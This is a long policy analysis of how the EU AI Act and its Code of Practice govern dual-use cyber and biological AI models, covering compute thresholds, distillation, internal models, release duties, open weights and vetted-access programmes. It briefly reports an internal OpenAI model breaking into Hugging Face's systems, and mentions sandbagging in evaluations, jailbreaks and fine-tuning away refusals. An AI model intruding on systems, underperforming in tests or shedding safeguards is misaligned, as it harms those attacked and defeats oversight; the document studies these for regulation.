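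The Commission expects few modifications to reach these figures at present. This spares most small firms, but it also leaves out modifications that make a model more dangerous using little compute. Fine-tuning all 400 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 5,000 times less than the limit. That could be enough to stop an open-weight model refusing requests for attack code. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could argue that the person responsible has become a provider, which nobody could predict from the compute limit.

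### Why compute is becoming a weaker sign of danger

A compute threshold is easy to check in advance and spares most small companies from any assessment. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and several developments are making training compute a less reliable guide to that.

As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model can fall below the compute threshold. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in three years, a quarter of the threshold. It could still be used to attack a hospital that had not improved its defences, but its provider would no longer have to notify the Commission.

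The Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", but it is unclear whether that means lowering or raising it. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same abilities. If developers of the leading models use ever more compute, it would have to rise to cover only those models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. A model could then leave the category because stronger ones had appeared, even though it had not become any safer.

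Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, question this comparison with the most advanced models. They see no clear reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when those models cause it. The objection also applies to cyberattacks, but less strongly, because defenders can use a newer model to fix the flaws that an older one would find.

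Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which were generated by a teacher with 400 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the teacher's text takes about 0.8 × 10^24. The total, 2.6 × 10^24, is about a quarter of the 10^25 threshold, but the student may have picked up much of what the teacher learned in a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

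The result may be different if one company makes both the teacher and the student. The Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle, which might include a distilled version. But the guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the student's total, so the provider cannot be certain whether to count it.

Compute used at run time doesn't count towards the threshold, but a user's spending on it can matter as much as the developer's spending on training. For example, if a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a system, and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred.

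Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, expect compute to become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve, and they ask the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters, and both have an interest in where the EU sets the thresholds. The argument is sound, but it supports more than one reform. A company might conclude that the rules should cover fewer large models, while a safety researcher might want them to cover more small ones.

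Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh also object that the threshold can exclude small systems embedded deep in critical infrastructure and include large models that few people rely on. This objection is stronger for accidents than for misuse, because an attacker can do serious damage with a model that hardly anyone else uses.

### Triggers based on measured capability

The main alternative is to test what a model can do. For example, a law could cover any model that finds and exploits flaws in a fixed share of programs it has never seen, without human help. It would then cover the distilled student if it was good enough at cyberattacks, but not a much larger model that was poor at them.

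A threshold based on test results would also be harder to plan for, because a developer can calculate compute in advance but can only forecast a test result. Such forecasts usually extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission already accepts them as evidence when a provider contests its classification. But a forecast can be wrong, and the developer learns the real result only after paying for the training.

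The result also depends on how testers run the test. The model with a 5% success rate would look weak if allowed one attempt and strong if allowed a hundred. A usable legal test would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the budget, and the authority would have to revise them as attackers' resources grew. Developers could also tune a model to score just below the limit, and a model whose training data happened to contain the answers could score misleadingly high.

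Testing models for generality would not solve the problem, because a narrow model can be more dangerous than a versatile one. Sun and colleagues describe a framework by Burden and others that identifies general-purpose models from four groups of abilities, including quantitative and logical reasoning. This could replace the 10^23 figure with something closer to the Act's definition, but a better measure of generality might leave out even more of the specialised dual-use models.

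The rules could combine a compute threshold with a capability test. Developers would have to run a standard test on models above a fairly low compute threshold, and the result would determine whether the systemic-risk duties apply. Developers would know in advance whether they had to test, though not what the result would be. More small companies would have to pay for testing, so the test would need to be cheap. The Commission could introduce much of this without a new law, because Article 51 lets it change the thresholds and add benchmarks through delegated acts.

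The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add its own category of "frontier AI". If its definition does not match the AI Act's, the same model could count as frontier AI under one law but not as a model with systemic risk under the other. Different definitions can be justified if the laws have different purposes, such as supporting European developers and controlling danger. But companies would have to classify each model twice, and a change to one threshold would not automatically change the other.

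### ESM3 and other biological models

The protein-design model ESM3 is an example of a model with dangers that the first stage does not recognise. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This can save researchers a lot of laboratory work. Qureshi and colleagues think it could also make the design, learn, build and weaponisation steps of an attack easier.

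Peppin and others, whose work Qureshi and colleagues discuss, consider today's biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk, but Sandberg and Nelson argue that making several steps easier raises an attacker's overall chance of success. In a hypothetical attack with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.8%. Raising four of the steps to 70% brings it to 3%, nearly four times as much. But if the attacker has almost no chance of obtaining the materials, the overall chance remains tiny even after such an increase. They therefore disagree largely about the steps that software does not help with.

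The Act could be read either way on whether ESM3 is general-purpose. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The typical examples in Recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video. ESM3 performs many different tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act does not say whether variety within one field is enough.

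The guidelines make it much harder to bring ESM3 under the rules. ESM3 does not generate human language, and it resembles a model for weather patterns or physical systems, which the Commission gives as an example of a model outside the rules. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to cover ESM3. It might still be covered as an exception, because the Commission accepts that a model can, in exceptional cases, be general-purpose without meeting its criterion.

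Qureshi and colleagues' compute figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version needs correcting. That version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, which by the usual formula takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, some 165 times less. The published figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that anyone can download falls below the 10^23 FLOP threshold and also fails the language requirement.

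Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to read "generality" broadly, designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, and revise the guidelines to match. They suggest dropping the language requirement from the guidelines. That change alone would bring the largest version of ESM3 under the rules, but probably not the open version. The company already keeps the largest version behind safety filters. They also suggest a test for models that perform many tasks within one specialised field, which would work better if the Commission also lowered or dropped the compute figure for such models.

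Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which Qureshi and colleagues take as a sign that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. But the annex applies only to general-purpose models, so the phrase could equally refer to a chatbot that also reads DNA. To designate ESM3, the Commission would also have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and there is no obvious way to compare a protein-design model with a chatbot.

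The cleanest solution would be an amendment letting the Commission designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues call this robust but slow. It would also give the Commission more discretion, so developers of specialised models would need published criteria for each field.

The proposed European Biotech Act is mainly meant to strengthen Europe's biotechnology industry, but Qureshi and colleagues suggest that this kind of legislation could require risk assessments for biological AI tools. A biotechnology law could name those tools directly and avoid the argument about generality.

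It could also act at a later step, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Screening can work whichever model produced the design, including one that an attacker downloaded years earlier. It is weaker against someone who can make DNA without a supplier, or whose design doesn't resemble any known threat. For biological models, screening may well reduce risk more than a perfect definition of "general-purpose" would.

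### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act mainly regulates products on the market, but a model can cause harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had played the broadest confirmed role, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act.

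The argument against covering models that companies keep to themselves starts with the definition of a provider, who must place a model on the EU market. This normally means supplying it to others for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, which these companies do not do. According to Recital 97, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the duties also should not apply to models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

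The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the condition that the model must not pose systemic risk, so the exemption does not extend to the most capable models. This strongly suggests how the Commission would read the law, but it doesn't settle the question, because a model that loses the exemption must still meet the Act's other conditions.

Internal use might bring a model under the AI Act in at least two ways. First, the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes much of the code for a service sold in Europe could well qualify. Second, the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU, and under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds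 it into such a system. On that reading, an internal assistant could bring its model under the Act if engineers use it in Dublin but not if they use it only in San Francisco, and location would be an odd basis for a safety rule.

Another obstacle is the exclusion for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways to bring internal models within the law and tests them against the exclusions, especially this one. A developer could argue that a model qualifies if it only helps to build better AI. But Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies automated AI research as one of the most consequential, and potentially concerning, uses of internal models, so a broad reading of the exclusion would leave out one of the uses that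 most needs supervision.

There is a reasonable case for some exclusion, because a company must run a model to learn whether it is dangerous, and heavy duties on every experiment could discourage testing. The Commission's approach is clearer when the company plans to release the model. It treats the lifecycle of such a model as starting with the main training run and expects the provider to manage risks throughout. The difficult cases are models that a company never releases, or releases only as a smaller distilled version.

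The guidelines could make this more predictable by stating when internal testing ends and internal use begins. For example, the Commission could say that it will treat a model above 10^25 FLOP as covered once staff use it for any work other than developing and testing it. Companies could follow this rule fairly easily, but the Court of Justice might reject it as going beyond the Act. The question has some urgency. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that incidents at AI companies were the first test of the Act's enforcement.

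## Conditions for releasing a model, closed or open

A provider does not need a licence to release a dual-use model in the EU. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider itself must decide whether it is safe enough to release, and must be able to justify that decision to the AI Office.

*Article 55* of the AI Act sets the underlying duties. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (*Article 55*, reprinted by RGPD) and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to get harmful results from the model. The article sets no pass mark, so the developer of a flaw-finding model could not tell from it how many tests to run or which results would rule out a release.

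The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the missing detail. It sets out ten safety and security commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that these commitments go far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough providers adopt the Code.

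### From the end of training to release

On 5 April 2027, a hypothetical company finishes training a general-purpose model that is strong at finding flaws. It plans to release the model in the EU on 7 June. The model is the company's first above 10^25 FLOP. The company has signed the Code, and it notified the Commission on 4 January, before the training run began.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline for this model | Rule or standard |
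|---|---|---|---|
| Written risk framework | The company | 1 February | Rule on the date, standard on the content ("state-of-the-art") |
| List of risks | The Code for four risks, the company for any others | Before release | Rule for the four, standard for the others |
| Evaluations | The company's testers and outside evaluators | Before release | Standard ("state-of-the-art") |
| Decision that the risk is acceptable | The company, using criteria in its framework | Before release | Standard ("acceptable") |
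| Safeguards | The company | Before release | Standard ("appropriate") |
| Security of the weights | The company | From development until it publishes or deletes the weights | Mostly rules (listed measures or equivalents) |
| Model report | The company writes it, and the AI Office may accept a delay | 7 June, or 28 June with an interim report | Rule on the date |

The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of its models. The company must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In this case the first deadline applies, so the framework is due two months before training ends. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days. A company writing its first framework could start from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by the American evaluation organisation METR, which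 applies the Code to an imaginary developer.

The early deadline is useful because the framework must contain the criteria for acceptable risk, so the company commits to them before it knows how the finished model performs. The company can still change the criteria after seeing the results, but it must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Cyber offence includes making large-scale attacks significantly easier, for example by automating the discovery of flaws, so a signatory that built its model for defenders must still assess this risk. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes,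 but they have much more discretion over which of these to include.

The evaluations must measure what the model could do for a determined attacker. Samwald and colleagues expect testers to match the skill and resources of likely attackers and, where appropriate, to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This makes it less likely that a model looks weak only because testers gave it one attempt. Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, but does not require it.

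The company then compares the results with its own criteria. For each of the four listed risks, it must have defined measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in the tests, failures of safeguards and improvements after release.

Suppose the company's top tier begins where a model can break into a well-defended test network in 20% of attempts. The company thinks that better tools could double the model's success rate, so it sets its limit at 10%. If the model scores 12%, it has not reached the tier, but the company cannot release it without safeguards that reduce the risk. A competitor that expects a smaller improvement might set the limit at 15% and release an identical model as it is. Both companies could be following the Code if each can justify its margin.

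This is the least predictable part of the process, because nobody outside the company has defined "acceptable". A regulator has some reason not to set the 10% figure today, because the test might no longer measure anything important within months. But a provider in a close race has an obvious reason to choose a generous limit, and the AI Office would have to argue about the justification case by case.

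If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It might filter requests for attack code, train the model to refuse them or at first give access only to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The Code does not require any particular safeguard, so the company can use better ones as they appear but cannot be sure which the AI Office will consider sufficient.

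Security of the weights is easier to plan for. The company must protect them against insiders and against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. It must also protect them against other attackers it expects, such as foreign intelligence services, and the developer of a model that is strong at finding flaws should probably expect them. The listed measures include a register of every place that holds a copy, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and a check every six months of who can access the weights. The company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

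Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report on the model, its test results, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and may not see it until the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. The interim report must justify the release but need not include all the test results, so customers might use the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees them all.

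### Guidance that narrows an open-ended duty

The Code also requires the company to "clearly define responsibilities" for managing systemic risk, to give enough resources to the people responsible, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Read alone, the first requirement could mean anything from naming one employee to setting up a whole department.

Samwald and colleagues narrowed this duty by including a safe harbour. The Code presumes a company has met the duty if it has four functions in place, as appropriate for its risks. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks from their own work. An executive with no responsibility for that work monitors how they do this, and an audit function checks the whole arrangement. Smaller companies can use simpler versions of these functions.

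In October 2026, the EU's Publications Office released a longer guide, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It also gives providers a list of priorities and a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. This kind of guidance makes a standard easier to apply, but it cannot bind the Court of Justice, and a company could complete the checklist and still ignore its risk officer's advice.

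GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* gives similar help with another part of the Code, which requires providers to specify in the model report how they intend the model to behave, including which topics it should refuse and how it should rank conflicting instructions. A checklist for acceptable risk is much harder to write, because acceptable risk depends on evidence about attackers and defences, and that evidence changes with each new model.

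### The shortage of outside evaluators

The Code requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model as well as the company's own staff. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. It is also exempt if it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days.

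These periods leave little room in the imagined timetable. If the company opened its call on the day training ended, the call would close around 3 May. Testing would take another 20 business days, until about 31 May, a week before release. If the tests showed that the model needed new safeguards, the company would almost certainly have to postpone the release. It would do better to find its evaluators while the model was in training.

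Evaluators may be hard to find in Europe. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The Code allows a company to use a foreign evaluator, but European authorities then depend on expertise from outside the EU. A company that searches for an evaluator and finds none is excused from outside testing, so a shortage of evaluators can weaken this safeguard. The company must treat the missing tests as a source of extra uncertainty, but it decides how much to widen its safety margin.

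The Commission intends to propose criteria for outside evaluators and to fund an EU evaluation capacity, which must cover cybersecurity. It expects the capacity to be operational in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), which may be too late for a model due out in June. The new body's tests will inform both the provider's decision and the AI Office's supervision, but it will not certify that models comply with the Act.

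A public evaluator could also make outside tests more independent. The Code excludes evaluators that depend financially on the provider, but the provider still chooses who tests its model, and an evaluator that wants more work has some reason to please the provider. A body with secure public funding would have less reason to do so. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups asked EU leaders in November for the means to verify what providers report about compute and test results. The groups argued that the most demanding duties currently depend on the providers' own declarations.

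### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard (a technical standard written for the Act) must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

The European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories of the Code adhere to it, and it promises them greater predictability and less paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect smaller fines.

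The Code's opening objectives state that even full adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Only a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties the standard covers. The imagined company could therefore complete every step on time and still face a dispute over whether 10% was a reasonable limit. Signing the Code makes the procedure fairly predictable but does much less to make the outcome predictable.

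The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter affects only a few of them, because most do not develop models with systemic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only this chapter, which matters most for dual-use models, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reported that xAI had criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach".

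According to Kroet (2025), Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories either. The American government accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that companies have a choice, but they are under pressure to sign because refusing leaves them less certain about how the Commission will treat them.

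### Exemptions for open-weight models

A company that publishes its model's weights may have fewer documentation duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, providers must use a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 also exempts non-EU providers of open-source models from appointing a representative in the EU.

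These exemptions end when a model poses systemic risk. They make sense for an ordinary model, because anyone who builds on it can examine the published weights and instructions. But publishing a model does not show whether it can be used to hack a hospital's computer systems, and does not stop anyone from trying. The provider of an open model with systemic risk therefore has the same duties under Article 55 as the provider of a closed one.

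This division works only if models are classified correctly. The distilled model in the earlier example falls below the compute threshold, so its developer could probably publish the weights without documentation or safety tests, even if the model had learned much of its teacher's ability to attack software. The open-source exemption would then remove duties from a model that needed more supervision, unless the Commission designated the model or the developer concluded that it had high-impact capabilities.

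### Why safeguards fail after download

The provider of a closed model can tighten its filters or close an attacker's account, but neither step affects a copy on the attacker's own computer.

*Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the Brussels think tank CFG, describes how quickly developers lose control of a model after releasing its weights. People copy the weights to other sites and share them directly with each other. Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning takes little money or expertise, and thousands of models without refusals are already on Hugging Face. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. Meta's models, for example, were allegedly used for military purposes even though the licence banned it.

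Staged access has the same limitation. A provider can begin with vetted users and publish the weights later, and the Code lists this as a possible safeguard. But once the provider publishes the weights, it cannot restrict access to vetted users again, even if, a month later, a researcher discovers a new way to use the model in attacks.

Safeguards inside the model may last longer. A provider can remove dangerous biological data before training, so that the model never learns some of what an attacker needs. CFG also recommends research on tamper-resistant models and on "unlearning", which tries to erase selected abilities, but warns that a determined attacker may defeat either. Someone with the right data could also train the missing ability back in, although CFG notes that such data are often harder to obtain than the model. Removing dangerous knowledge from a flaw-finding model would also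 remove much of what defenders want.

The Code does not prohibit open-weight release, but its tests are harder for an open model to pass. Safeguards must suit the way the company distributes the model and resist attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. In the imagined case, the model scored 12%, above the limit of 10%. A closed release might still be acceptable with good filters and vetted users. The company could hardly count on either in an open release, so the model would fail unless the company reduced the tested ability itself.

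The reporting deadline also matters more for open models. If the AI Office receives the full test results three weeks after a closed release and finds a serious mistake, the company can still restrict access. After an open release, the company can stop hosting the file but cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. A simple rule requiring the full report some weeks before publication would give the AI Office a chance to object before anyone can download the model.

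Under the Code, the duty to protect a model's weights ends when the provider publishes them. It also does not apply to a closed model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. The second exemption is reasonable because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one already free to download. But the Code does not explain how to compare two models when one is weaker in general and the other is weaker at cyberattacks. A model specialised in finding software flaws might be inferior to an open model on most tests and still be the one a criminal would want to steal.

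In November 2026, Mistral signed an international declaration promising shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Mistral could use such a mechanism to stop a model on its own servers, but it has no comparable control over copies of the models it has published.

### What Europe gains from open models

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to scan its software without sending sensitive code to a foreign company. Its staff can adapt the model to old medical equipment, and no provider can cut off their access. Independent researchers can study such a model directly and look for dangers that the developer missed. A small software firm can build a product on it without negotiating a contract.

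The Commission recommends that organisations use open-source models to find and fix flaws faster, but warns in its Action Plan that as open models improve, the strongest capabilities will become increasingly accessible to criminals. These positions are consistent, because the Commission is advising defenders to use models that attackers can already download. Neither position settles whether a company should publish a much stronger model.

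The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. CFG cites a European Commission study which found that the roughly €1 billion EU companies invested in open-source software in 2018 added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the economy. Those figures are for ordinary software, which often runs on a cheap computer, whereas a very large AI model needs expensive hardware and skilled staff. CFG recognises that most European organisations would have to build the surrounding infrastructure themselves or combine services from several suppliers.

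Much of the benefit currently comes from models made outside Europe. CFG says Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen dominate the market, and estimates that Mistral's models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones. Mistral has since introduced Large 4, which it promoted as the strongest open-weight model built outside China (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). In the same week, Politico reported that a large German technology firm had switched from Mistral to Chinese open models.

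Large 4 has a trillion parameters, but whether it crosses the compute threshold depends on how many are active per token and how much data Mistral trained it on. Mistral could therefore have full duties under Article 55 for one model and few for another of the same total size.

In October 2026, officials confirmed to Politico that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's science service) were testing the Chinese models, Stanciuc reports. ENISA is testing a couple of them, while the Joint Research Centre runs the models on its own secure computers as part of a wider study that includes American and European systems. The Centre did not need special access from the developers, which shows a practical advantage of open weights for a regulator.

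The Joint Research Centre's study covers abilities, weaknesses and risks, but one official told Politico that safety and security were not its main focus. It therefore cannot replace the evaluations that Article 55 requires. A Chinese developer that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market must carry out these evaluations even if it has not signed the Code. However, a European hospital may find the weights online long before anyone establishes whether the developer carried them out.

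### Open release against restriction

The disagreement depends heavily on what attackers already have. If they can download a Chinese model that is just as good at finding flaws, keeping Mistral's model closed gives hospitals little extra protection. Keeping it closed also pushes European users towards American services or Chinese weights. CFG reports that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average, so restricting one model may not delay attackers for long.

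This argument is weaker for the first open model to reach a new level of ability. Providers can also use it to justify a long series of small steps. If each of ten releases is only 5% better than the last, each provider can say it added very little, but the tenth model is about 63% better than the one attackers had at the start. Regulators would need to compare a new model with a fixed reference point as well as with its latest competitor.

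A second disagreement is whether attackers or defenders can use the model faster. Suppose it can find 1,000 serious flaws in software used by European hospitals. If the provider publishes the weights immediately, attackers and defenders can find all 1,000 at the same time. If defenders get the model three months earlier and fix 80% of the flaws, 200 are left for attackers to find when the weights are published. This head start helps less if hospitals are slow to install the fixes. A much longer delay may add little protection, because other developers will probably publish a similar model in the meantime.

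Delaying a model's open release helps less with biological risks. A software company can send out a fix within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer, and nobody can prepare one for every pathogen a model might help design. A provider might therefore reasonably release a cyber-capable model openly after a few months but keep a model with comparable biological abilities closed indefinitely.

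CFG proposes tiers of openness, in which more capable models would need stronger evidence of safety before publication. It points out that the industry has no commonly adopted standard for such decisions, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tiers would make release more predictable if an authority fixed the tests and limits in advance. If each provider chose its own, it would remain unclear what counts as acceptable risk.

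The best argument for starting with restricted access is that a provider can publish a closed model later but cannot take back an open one. This supports waiting when the evidence is poor, but not keeping every strong model closed forever. Waiting also hurts defenders who do not get early access. A regional hospital gains nothing from a three-month head start if the provider gives the model only to large American companies.

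## Who may use restricted models

A provider that keeps a dual-use model closed has to decide who may use it, and EU law has little influence on that decision. The provider can restrict access in order to reduce systemic risk, but the AI Act does not give a hospital or a power company a right to use the model.

Structured access means restricting a model, or some of its abilities, to vetted users under set conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI use it for their strongest cybersecurity models, and both changed their conditions during 2026.

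### How structured access works

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. To join, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. The key is a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Without it, a criminal who learned an approved expert's password could use the expert's access. Companies apply through a separate process, in which an administrator of the company's account submits the application.

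OpenAI may then ask about the applicant organisation's security skills and the defensive work it plans. According to OpenAI, the decision depends on factors such as risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

Under standard safeguards, OpenAI's models refuse some requests that look like hacking, even when they come from defenders. Two access tiers reduce these refusals. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, makes certain models refuse less often for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply for, is meant for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. It reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, and gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Organisations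 need further approval to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

The terms of use allow only lawful security work on systems that users own, run or have explicit permission to test. Users may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

To enforce such terms, a provider needs some record of what its users do. Approval for Daybreak does not include "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store a customer's requests. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from internet addresses on an approved list. Records help a provider catch an approved user who starts attacking other people's systems, but they can also leave an American company holding details of unfixed flaws in a European power grid.

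Finally, a provider can withdraw access. OpenAI may do so if an individual's account no longer meets the security requirements, and the person then has to reapply even after correcting the settings. If someone fails the identity check, support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to approve them again.

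A provider can also restrict what all users can do with a model. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos model. Fable 5 blocks some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Anthropic also lets companies on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, users receive only certain results, such as a flaw or a patch, and cannot get the model to carry out an attack. This lets many more defenders use the model. But a description of an unfixed flaw also helps an attacker, so Anthropic still relies on customers to scan only code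 they are entitled to scan.

### From invitations to applications

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model for defence, but did not release it publicly. Fortune (2026) named nine partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

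A good reason to start with large software makers is that they can fix flaws for all their users. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer, whereas a hospital that finds the same flaw has to wait for Microsoft to fix it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But this policy favours companies that are already powerful. Axios describes the AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because access to their models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent and data.

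In May, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI called the initiative its EU Cyber Action Plan, which is separate from the European Commission's Action Plan of July. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

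A day later, Devdiscourse's *OpenAI Expands Cyber Defence with European Partnerships* (2026) named Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA among the European companies receiving the model through Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme was also open to verified energy companies.

In early June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A TechCrunch report reproduced in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden among them. The new partners included power, water and telecommunications companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports Anthropic's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SecurityWeek reported that by August Anthropic was expanding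 the project "alongside US government partners".

Security teams can now apply for access to Mythos. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access, which did not include Mythos, with three tiers that do. Anthropic offers the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams and, through a separate programme, to life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A European company that Anthropic did not invite in April can therefore apply, although Anthropic still decides whether to grant access.

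### ENISA's wait for Mythos

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to obtain Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

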